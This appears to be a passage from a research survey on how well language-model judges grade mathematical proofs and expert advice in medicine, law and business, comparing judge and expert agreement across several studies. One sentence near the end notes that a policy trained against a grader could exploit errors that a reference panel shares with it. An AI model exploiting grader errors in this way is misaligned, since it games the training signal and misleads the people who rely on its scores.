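The table shows seven of the eleven model configurations that judged the proofs without seeing a reference solution. The last column is calculated assuming that 30% of submitted proofs are valid.

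| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 40% |

Accepting every proof would give 30% in the last column, so approval from Claude Opus 4.8 raises the chance that a proof is valid by only ten points. Approval from GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting raises it by 26 points, but the model rejects a fifth of the valid proofs.

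GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 also made up the jury that NVIDIA's team used to audit its olympiad proofs. Their joint verdict is stricter than any one model's, but the jury may still have passed some incorrect proofs.

These rates don't apply to ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately picked difficult cases. They had a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview, check each candidate proof several times and dropped the ones that were easy for it to judge, which left mostly proofs on which its verdicts conflicted. Judges would probably do better on a normal batch, which includes proofs that are obviously right or wrong. The selected proofs may be more like those left at the end of a long search, though, since a search also discards proofs that a verifier can easily reject.

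The standard for validity also accounts for some of the errors. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 11 were invalid only because they cited the wrong earlier step or lemma. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example in objecting to the omission of a routine step. The prompt may have encouraged this with its instruction to be conservative about steps that were plausible but not fully justified.

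Most of the wrong acceptances involved more serious errors. In 51 of the 112 cases, the proof asserted an important intermediate claim without adequate support, and in 14 it was incomplete, for instance because it left out a necessary case. Detecting a missing case requires checking the proof against what the whole argument needs, not just checking each line against the one before.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

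Kong and colleagues also had their meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, give each of the judges' explanations one of four scores:

| Judge's output | Score |
|---|---|
| Right verdict, and every important error found | 1 |
| Right verdict, with the main error found but others missed or a few invented | 0.75 |
| Right verdict, with the main error missed or many invented | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |

A judge that accepts a valid proof has no errors to explain and gets the full score, so counting explanations hardly changed the true-positive rates. But it lowered the true-negative rate from 73.3% to 55.1% for GPT-5.5, from 70.6% to 55.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 37.9% to 35.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

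This drop understates the problem, because a rejection for an entirely wrong reason still gets half a point. If the published true-negative rates are averages of these scores, GPT-5.5's correct rejections averaged about 0.75 points, so at least half of them had something missing or wrong in the explanation. The same calculation gives at least two fifths across all 11 configurations, about twice the share that the averages seem to suggest. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a proof, but when it did so correctly, its explanations averaged 0.92 points.

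gpt-oss-120b caught fewer than 40% of invalid proofs as a judge, but it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time as the meta-verifier, when it had the expert's annotations.

### Writing proofs and checking them

Kong and colleagues found only a weak rank correlation (0.21) between how well models check proofs and how well they write them. They tested 11 model configurations on 31 doctoral-level problems, using 91 proofs from VerifierBench to measure checking and new proofs by the same configurations to measure writing. They scored each judge by the harmonic mean of its true-positive and true-negative rates, taking its explanations into account.

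Models that were better at writing proofs rejected more of the invalid proofs (correlation 0.78), but they also tended to reject more of the valid ones, which cancelled much of the advantage. GPT-5.5-xhigh had the highest success rate as a writer (62%) but accepted only 53% of the valid proofs it judged. GLM-5.2 was the best judge, and as a writer it succeeded on 36% of the problems. With 11 configurations and 91 proofs, the exact order of the judges is uncertain, but the results do not support choosing a checker by its ability to write proofs.

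The errors GPT-5.5 makes in its own proofs also differ in kind from those it misses in other proofs. When it failed to prove something, the most common cause was a bad start, such as trying to refute a true statement. Only 28 of its 94 failures came from faulty reasoning steps or structural faults like a missing case, but these two types made up 99 of the 112 errors it missed in other proofs. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model can avoid an error in its own work without being able to spot it elsewhere. The counts alone don't establish this, because these types may be the most common errors in the 888 proofs. Also, the trained verifier, rather than experts, decided which of GPT-5.5's own proofs had failed.

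### The trained verifier's score of 82.1

That verifier started as Intern-S2-Preview, the model that had selected the proofs. Training on expert annotations of difficult proofs made it better at catching errors but too likely to reject valid proofs, because most of those proofs were flawed. At one stage it rejected 79.8% of invalid proofs but accepted only 56.8% of valid ones.

To balance the data, Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggested corrections, then added about 1,200 repaired proofs that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had approved. The share of valid proofs that the verifier accepted rose to 81.4%, while the share of invalid proofs that it rejected fell to 77.0%. Requiring eight passes brought these rates to 79.4% and 85.0%. Their harmonic mean is 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5-xhigh on the same 94 proofs. If 30% of submitted proofs were valid,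 69% of those the system accepted would be valid.

Training probably accounts for only part of the lead over GPT-5.5. The trained system is also given a reference solution, which the judges in the main benchmark did not have, and it checks each proof eight times. The 94 test proofs were new to it, but its training data included other proofs of problems from the same benchmark. It also learned partly from proofs that other models had approved, so it may have learned to miss some of the same errors.

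### Graders with a reference proof and a marking scheme

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's ProofAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines for that problem. It grades proofs for IMO-ProofBench on the olympiad's seven-point scale. A correct proof gets 7, a nearly correct one 6, a mostly wrong one with some useful results 1, and a worthless one 0.

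ProofAutoGrader and human experts both graded 840 solutions, 60 from each of 14 models. The correlation between a model's average grade from ProofAutoGrader and its average from the experts was 0.96 on the basic half of the benchmark and 0.93 on the advanced half. Across 170 internal systems that DeepMind built while preparing for the 2025 olympiad, the correlation was 0.87. It may have been lower there because versions of one company's system differ less in quality than 14 separate models do.

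The grades for individual solutions were less dependable. The grader most often confused worthless proofs with mostly wrong ones, which matters little because both are clear failures. But it also sometimes missed high-level logical errors, and sometimes penalised correct solutions that used an unusual approach. Luong and colleagues therefore advise using the grader alongside human checks when individual results matter, and used human grades for their own main results on proofs.

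The difficulty lies in judging proofs. When prompted to do the easier task of comparing a short final answer with the known one, the same model agreed with people on 791 of 800 solutions.

The researchers also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded proofs, to test judges that are given no reference solution or grading guidelines. The judge places each proof in one of four categories of roughly equal size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best of the five models tested, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 44.3% of the time.

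### Good rankings from unreliable grades

Gemini 2.5 Pro can rank systems well and still misplace more than half of the individual proofs partly because a system's score is an average over 30 problems. If the grader's errors on different proofs are independent, many of them cancel. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the systems' true average grades, $\sigma$ the typical error on a single proof and $n$ the number of proofs per system. The correlation between the grader's averages and the true ones is then

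$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}}$$

On the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, the 14 models' human grades give an $s$ of about 1.16 points out of 7. A grader that was typically off by 2.5 points on each proof could turn a failing 4 into a pass. With 30 proofs per model, the formula gives such a grader a correlation of 0.93, the same as Luong and colleagues found. Their grader's actual errors may be smaller than this, but we can't tell from the correlation alone.

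The 14 models scored between 2.9% and 65.7% on the advanced problems, a range wide enough for even a noisy average to separate the strong from the weak. But a typical error of 2.5 points per proof leaves an error of about 6.5 percentage points in each model's average, which could easily reverse the order of o3 (20.5%) and GPT-5 (20.0%).

ProofAutoGrader is a Gemini model, and so are several of the systems it ranks. If it favours Gemini models, averaging its grades over more proofs would not remove that bias.

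Comparing two proofs can also work better than grading them one at a time. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs per problem for a set of hard competition problems and then choose the best. A single attempt succeeded about 26% of the time. Choosing by individual verdicts or scores raised this to 36%, and choosing by a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%. The judge's general strictness doesn't matter in a comparison, but a tournament always produces a winner, even when all eight proofs are wrong.

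### Cheap judges with a reference proof

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) used three inexpensive open models to regrade the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench. The models were given a reference solution and a general rubric, but not the marking scheme for each problem. A proof passed if it scored at least 6, and the human graders had passed 34% of the proofs. The third column below is calculated from his other figures.

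| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that humans also passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2% | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.3% | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| Majority of the three | 91.2% | 83.8% | 74.4% |
| All three | 77.7% | 93.2% | 85.5% |

On a sample of 200 proofs, the best of these judges agreed with the human verdicts about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. gpt-oss-120b cost about a hundredth as much per proof as Claude.

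The human grader failed 45 of the proofs that all three judges passed, or about one in seven. Of these, 32 were close calls, with a human grade of 4 or 5, which the judges could not give because their prompt allowed only 0, 1, 6 and 7. The other 13, about 4% of the proofs that all three judges passed, had grades of 3 or lower.

Grayzel had predicted that requiring all three judges to agree would also give the best overall agreement on 600 proofs he had set aside, but it only made acceptances more reliable, and it rejected more valid proofs. The same trade-off appeared on a second set of 435 proofs, where 88.7% of the unanimous acceptances were right but the rule accepted only 58.5% of valid proofs. The ranking of the individual judges reversed completely on the second set, with Gemma going from worst to best, so a developer can't assume that the best judge on one set of proofs will be the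 best on another.

gpt-oss-120b rejected 81.8% of invalid proofs in Grayzel's tests but only 38.7% on VerifierBench. The reference solution supplied in Grayzel's tests is an obvious explanation for the gap, but VerifierBench also has more advanced problems, proofs selected for being hard to judge, and a stricter standard for validity. Grayzel does not claim that his results would hold without a reference.

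Dekoninck and colleagues gave the same judges the same proofs with and without the official solution. The solution made little difference. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 2.7 points, and the largest gain for any of the eight judges was 4.7 points. Most of these problems came from high-school competitions, so strong models may already have known the solutions or been able to work them out. A reference may help more on problems that the judge can't solve, but none of these experiments tests that separately.

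### Human agreement in the Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 model-written proofs of 1,010 problems. Thirteen judges, all former olympiad contestants or national finalists, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions wouldn't have prevented them.

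GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, and on 90.8% when it took the majority of five attempts. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models had reached human level as judges of these proofs. The comparison with humans is reasonable for overall agreement, but a grader that rejected every proof would have agreed with the human verdict 64% of the time. If GPT-5 was equally likely to misjudge correct and incorrect proofs, about 18% of the proofs it accepted were incorrect.

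Models also tended to be worse at judging their own proofs than those by other models. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of those by three other models. Of the four models tested on one another's proofs, all but Qwen3-235B were least accurate on their own.

The human graders in both Dekoninck and colleagues' project and AdvancedMathBench could see a model's notes on possible faults, which might have biased their verdicts towards the models' verdicts. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in agreement between human graders and o4-mini after introducing the notes. The AdvancedMathBench annotators were told not to trust the notes.

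Models appear to be much worse judges on VerifierBench than in the corpus, even though the models in VerifierBench are newer. This is probably because VerifierBench has harder mathematics and leaves out the easy verdicts. Research mathematics is even further from school competitions, and often there is no reference solution to consult.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and selected the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

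Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. If each family has one main result, about 216 had no formal proof. OpenAI warned that results without one might contain errors.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on the wrong sign, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete formal version. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting some claims. It is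 unclear who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae credits outside experts.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this counts only the problems found so far and is not an error rate. Checking the rest will be slow. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant, and that only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The writing also slows readers down. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read were better at citing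 other people's work.

A mathematician at Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that when she asked GPT-5.6 Sol, it described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". This verdict is hard to assess without knowing the model's error rates on research mathematics. Suppose that 194 of the 216 results without formal proofs are right and 22 are wrong. A judge with GPT-5.5's rates from VerifierBench would reject 16 of the wrong ones and 41 of the right ones, so nearly three quarters of its rejections would be mistaken. If most of the results were wrong, the same verdict would be much stronger evidence of an error.

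A Lean proof is stronger evidence than a model's assessment, but it certifies only the formal statement and argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, did not match the argument in the written paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, the formal check would support the result but leave the written argument unverified, so mathematicians would still have to read it.

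## Model judges against experts in medicine, law and business

Two doctors, lawyers or managers assessing the same advice agree much less often than two mathematicians checking the same proof, who usually agree, and no formal checker can determine whether the advice is correct. Researchers therefore compare how often a model judge agrees with experts to how often the experts agree with one another. If the judge's rate is at least as high, they often conclude that it could stand in for an expert. Whether the judge is also right depends on why the experts disagree and on which answers the judge gets wrong.

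### Where judges do about as well as another expert

In HealthBench, experts write the marking criteria and a model applies them. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Its conversations cover seven themes and are scored on five axes. Leading models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. The grader's average agreement with physicians would show little about those cases.

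Physicians can also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. The model graders agreed fairly well with the medical experts whose labels Mahmoud and colleagues used, but that result is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second expert would have agreed with those labels.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, compared model judges with human experts. They asked models to find formulas for 118 scientific problems and used judges to decide whether a formula matched a published law, whether it met a checklist of scientific requirements, and how much of a hidden law it had recovered. Five researchers with scientific training answered the same questions for 135 items each, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement between the judge and the experts' majority, measured by kappa, was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 on the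 three questions.

The task suited a model judge unusually well because much of the work was close to exact checking. The judge could compare the formula with the correct one for two of the questions, and for the checklist it could run code to test, for example, whether a quantity that can't be negative ever fell below zero.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge which of two research reports was better, a question with no reference answer. An automated research system had produced all the reports. Fifty experts with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI judged the same ten pairs, with five experts per pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of verdicts, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%. It also matched the experts' majority on eight of the ten pairs.

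The judge matched 68% of the experts' individual verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Because the experts disagreed with one another, even a judge that sided with the majority on every pair would have matched only 72% to 78%, depending on how the votes split. With only ten pairs, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may be no better than a typical expert.

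The largest comparison is the one by Han and colleagues, in which the judges had a reference answer. Three professionals with relevant expertise graded each of 1,994 answers. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, but only 27 also passed a test based on kappa:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{model}} - \mu_{\text{people}}}{\sigma_{\text{people}}}$$

Here $\kappa_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average kappa with the annotators, and $\mu_{\text{people}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{people}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the annotators' kappas with one another. Han and colleagues call a model "human-like" if it is within one standard deviation of the human mean. Twenty-three models were, and four were more than one standard deviation above the mean. These counts depend on the cut-off, and the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators.

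The top four models were Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Bagel 34B, none of which was a leading model when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. GPT-5's chat version only just passed the correlation test. It may be a worse judge of short answers, but because kappa measures only agreement with the annotators, it would also fall if a judge noticed errors they had missed.

| Comparison | Human raters | What the judge had | Agreement between people | Judge's agreement with people |
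|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, published law | 5 scientific researchers | the published law | kappa 0.62–0.88 | kappa 0.77 |
| Huang and colleagues, checklist | the same 5 | a list of requirements | kappa 0.82–0.91 | kappa 0.82 |
| Huang and colleagues, hidden law | the same 5 | the hidden law | kappa 0.74–0.90 | kappa 0.84 |
| Artiles and colleagues | 50 graduates in computing or AI | judging criteria only | 58% | 68% |
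| Han and colleagues | 3 professionals per answer | a reference answer | kappa 0.801 | kappa up to 0.813 |

The rows for Huang and colleagues slightly overstate the judge's agreement relative to the experts', because they compare the judge with the majority of five experts but each expert with only one other. A majority is easier to agree with because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. When Huang and colleagues compared the judge with one expert at a time, its kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 across the three questions, which still overlaps with the range for pairs of experts.

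### The Polish appeal-board examination

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues had already examined the limits of model judges in dietetics and mental health in 2024, using models that are now out of date. A Polish experiment from 2025 shows in much more detail how a judge can fail.

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its candidates take an examination in which they write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik (a Polish model with 11 billion parameters) on the 2025 examination. The official examining committee marked the models' papers by its usual standards. GPT-4o then marked the same papers, with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

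Each cell in the table gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Part of the examination (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
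| **Total (100)** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

The pass mark was 50. GPT-4o would have passed all three papers, but the committee failed them all. The committee's scores spanned 29 points, while GPT-4o's spanned 5. GPT-4o and the committee broadly agreed on language and style, at least for the two stronger papers, and disagreed most about whether the papers applied the right law. Claude's paper cited articles that don't exist, GPT-4.1's addressed a problem that wasn't in the case, and Bielik's was dated before the appeal it was deciding.

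A constant correction for leniency wouldn't solve this. Lowering GPT-4o's marks by 63 points would bring its average into line with the committee's, but the three papers would then score 25, 27 and 22 instead of the committee's 37, 30 and 8. The correlation between the two sets of totals is still 0.80, just high enough to pass Han and colleagues' correlation test. Three papers are too few for that figure to be statistically meaningful, but the example shows that a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement on which papers pass.

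GPT-4o had a reference in both studies. In the study by Han and colleagues, it correlated at 0.82 with the annotators on short answers that it could compare with another short text. But to mark a judgment, it had to decide whether each provision applied to the facts and supported the conclusion. The committee members admitted that GPT-4.1's paper had looked legally sound to them too at first glance, and that they noticed its faults only when they read closely. GPT-4o's marks are roughly what one would expect from a quick reading.

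This is strong evidence that a judge can fail badly at legal marking, but weak evidence of how often that happens, because it covers only one judge, from 2024, and three papers. The committee presumably knew that models had written the papers, and no second committee marked them to show how much human examiners would have differed. Strictness alone can't explain the gap, because citing a non-existent article is an error under any standard. A program could check whether each cited article exists, leaving the judge to decide the harder question of whether it is relevant.

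### How a judge can agree with experts better than they agree with each other

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026) reported a much larger comparison in business. Forty-seven experts in finance, marketing, product and general business wrote 413 questions from cases they had worked on, such as planning a restructuring that needs the consent of a German works council. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover. Two experts independently assessed the answers of six models, without knowing which model had written which answer. They scored each answer on five qualities, marked it against the checklist and ranked all six. The work took more than 4,000 hours.

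A single judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the same. Arnal and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the experts' stated rankings, the coefficient was 0.34 between two experts, 0.47 between the judge and one expert, and 0.54 between the judge and the average of the experts. By this measure, the judge agreed with an expert more than another expert did.

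An invented example shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. Two physicians and a model judge score eight medical answers out of 10, and an answer needs at least 5 to pass. One of them, answer H, recommends a dangerous dose.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Physician 2 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
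| Judge | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The physicians' scores correlate with each other at only 0.24 because they have different tastes in the ordinary answers. The judge's scores correlate at 0.70 with each physician's and 0.88 with their average, because they reflect no strong preferences and so fall near the middle on the seven answers where little is at stake. But the physicians agree completely about the dangerous answer, and the judge passes it.

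Something similar probably happened in EuroExec. Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's high correlation is an artefact of exaggerated scores. The experts' average scores for the six models ranged from 3.04 out of 5 for Mistral Large to 4.14 for Anthropic's Fable 5, while the judge's ranged from 2.72 to 4.54. Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's coefficient depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching them doesn't change. A more likely cause is that the judge favoured the generally stronger models more consistently than any one expert did.

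A rough calculation suggests that nearly half of the judge's apparent advantage over another expert could come from a general sense of which models are better, without any insight into particular answers. A judge that never read the answers and always ranked the models in their overall order, with Fable 5 first and Mistral Large last, would have a coefficient of about 0.40 with a single expert, compared with 0.34 between two experts and 0.47 for the real judge. This estimate uses the average ranks that the experts assigned and assumes that a model's chance of beating another rises in proportion to the gap between their average ranks.

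The exaggeration matters more when a developer applies a pass mark. Arnal and colleagues count a question as solved if the answer averages at least 3 out of 5 and meets at least 60% of its checklist. The experts gave Mistral Large an average score just above 3, while the judge's average was clearly below 3. The judge also credited it with 27% of the checklist points, and the experts with 38%. For Fable 5, the two checklist figures were nearly the same, at 61% and 62%. A judge with this pattern would rank the models correctly but understate how often the weaker ones gave acceptable advice. The researchers tested only one judge, so others may not show the same pattern.

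### Judges that agree with one another

When experts are too expensive, developers often check a judge against other judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) did this for an AI coach for dental-hygiene students. No dental-hygiene expert had graded the coach's answers. On six of seven measures, two judges small enough to run on local hardware agreed with two commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. DeShong and colleagues treat this agreement as a way to choose which judges experts should evaluate, not as evidence that the judges are accurate, since all four might share a bias.

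One of the commercial judges reported invented facts in answers where no other judge found any. A majority vote would discard those reports, but the votes can't show whether the judge was raising false alarms or had noticed something the others missed.

In June 2026, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues measured, in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, how much of the agreement between model judges reflects something that people also see. Their main test used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer, and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, judged the answers by the same rubrics. The human ratings came from a community-built benchmark, not a professional panel. One rubric measured task quality by requirements that a reader could verify. The other two covered whether the language was acceptable and whether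 the answer contained hallucinations.

The first three columns of figures are average correlations between individual raters. The last, calculated from those three, is the correlation the judges would have with one another if they shared only what they also share with people.

| Rubric | Between people | Between judges | Judges with people | Between judges, if they shared only what people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
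| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The calculation supposes that each rating is a mix of a shared quality and independent noise. If a judge's rating has a correlation of $a$ with that quality and a person's has a correlation of $b$, then two judges correlate at $a^2$, two people at $b^2$, and a judge and a person at $ab$. It follows that

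$$a^2 = \frac{(ab)^2}{b^2}$$

For hallucinations, the expected correlation between the judges is $0.239^2 / 0.364$, or 0.16. Their actual correlation was more than twice as high, so they must have had something else in common. They may have shared a preference for certain wording or had the same gaps in their knowledge of the languages, but the correlations can't show which. They may also have correctly identified the same errors that the people missed, but confirming that would require checking the answers.

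To compare a judge fairly with a person, Mukherjee and colleagues also set one rater aside and measured both that rater and the judge against the average of the other two. Other studies used an uneven comparison that favored the judges. On task quality, the judges' correlation with individual people was 0.42, below the 0.47 between people. Their correlation with the average of all three people was 0.52, which would have made the judges look better than human.

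Converted from angles to correlations, their results for panels of judges are as follows.

| Rubric | One judge | Average of five judges | One more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Averaging across judges helped on every rubric. On task quality, even two judges together did better than one more person, but on the other two rubrics, even five did worse. Each added judge helped less than the one before, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that on those two rubrics an unlimited number of similar judges would still fall short of a single person. That estimate extrapolates from only five judges, and the gap for hallucinations is tiny, at 0.43 against 0.44. It is safer to conclude that a panel removes the judges' individual errors but keeps the ones they share. This also limits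 the use of a reference panel during training, because the panel will not detect exploitation of an error it shares with the training grader.

Judges disagreed with people most on a set of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When 14 judges compared pairs of answers, their agreement (kappa) was 0.45 with one another and 0.13 with people. The benchmark merges the labels of 15 annotators into one set, so we can't tell how well the annotators agreed with one another, and their inconsistency may account for some of the gap. Training three open models on human labels spread out their scores but raised their correlation with people only from 0.08 to 0.13. One of these models reached a somewhat higher correlation, 0.18, when given human-rated examples while judging.

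The gap between how often judges agreed with one another and how often they agreed with people also varied widely by language. In the eight-language test, it was large in Bengali and very small in Telugu, so checking judges in one language is little guide to how they perform in another.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

Whether to average experts' verdicts depends on why the experts disagree. On one view, each question has a right answer, experts sometimes miss it, and taking a majority or an average removes most of the mistakes. This view fits the mathematical proofs, where most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error.

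On this view, the research-report study looks even better for the judge than its 68% suggests. If one report in each pair is really better and each expert independently recognises it 70% of the time, two experts will agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), as they did. A judge that is right with probability $j$ agrees with such an expert at a rate of

$$0.7j + 0.3(1 - j)$$

which equals 68% when $j$ is 0.95. The same assumptions predict that the judge would match the majority of five experts on eight pairs in ten, which is what Artiles and colleagues found. So the judge could be far more accurate than any of the experts who tested it. But the lower end of the confidence interval, 54%, corresponds to a $j$ of 0.60, which is worse than a single expert. If neither report is simply better, $j$ doesn't measure anything.

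EuroExec offers some support for averaging scores. Two experts' scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.29, yet the ten harshest experts and the ten most lenient ranked the models almost identically. As with the proof grades, individual differences mostly cancelled out, so averaging helps to rank models but not to assess a single answer.

The opposing view is that experts often disagree because they value different things, and that a single verdict hides those differences. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, using nine experts' scores of business proposals for qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They draw on earlier research in which majority voting erased consistent differences between annotators. An investor and an engineer who score the same proposal differently may both be applying sound standards.

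Lin and colleagues tried to get a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce each expert's scores. Without examples, it exactly matched the expert's score between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. After fine-tuning on a few of one expert's scores, its accuracy for that expert rose from 9% to 46%, although it barely changed for another. This suggests that some experts score in a consistent way that a model can learn. Part of the gain may only reflect how generous an expert is, and Lin and colleagues note that experts also change their own assessments over time, so some of the disagreement is noise.

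Each view fits some of the questions a judge has to answer. An expert can be wrong about whether a dose is dangerous or a legal article exists, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. But whether advice is good can depend on the person receiving it. Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges and people disagreed on health answers involving access to care, cost, unnecessary treatment and emotional tone. Advice to see a specialist may be medically correct but useless to someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest one.

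A majority label doesn't show whether the experts agreed or were divided. Suppose five physicians unanimously reject one answer because it recommends a dangerous dose, and reject another by three votes to two because they disagree about whether the patient should go to hospital that night. Both answers get the same label. A judge trained on these labels learns to reject both with equal confidence, and a policy trained against that judge gets no reward for telling the patient that doctors would disagree. Recording the share of experts who accepted each answer would preserve the difference, but would require several experts to review every answer.

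Asking experts to write down their standards doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Lin and colleagues gave the model an expert's stated criteria as well as the expert's professional background, its accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for only one. The model was small, and the experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may have been partly rationalisation. But rubric graders depend on the same kind of description. If experts can't describe everything they respond to, a grader can apply their rubric perfectly and still disagree with them about the answer.
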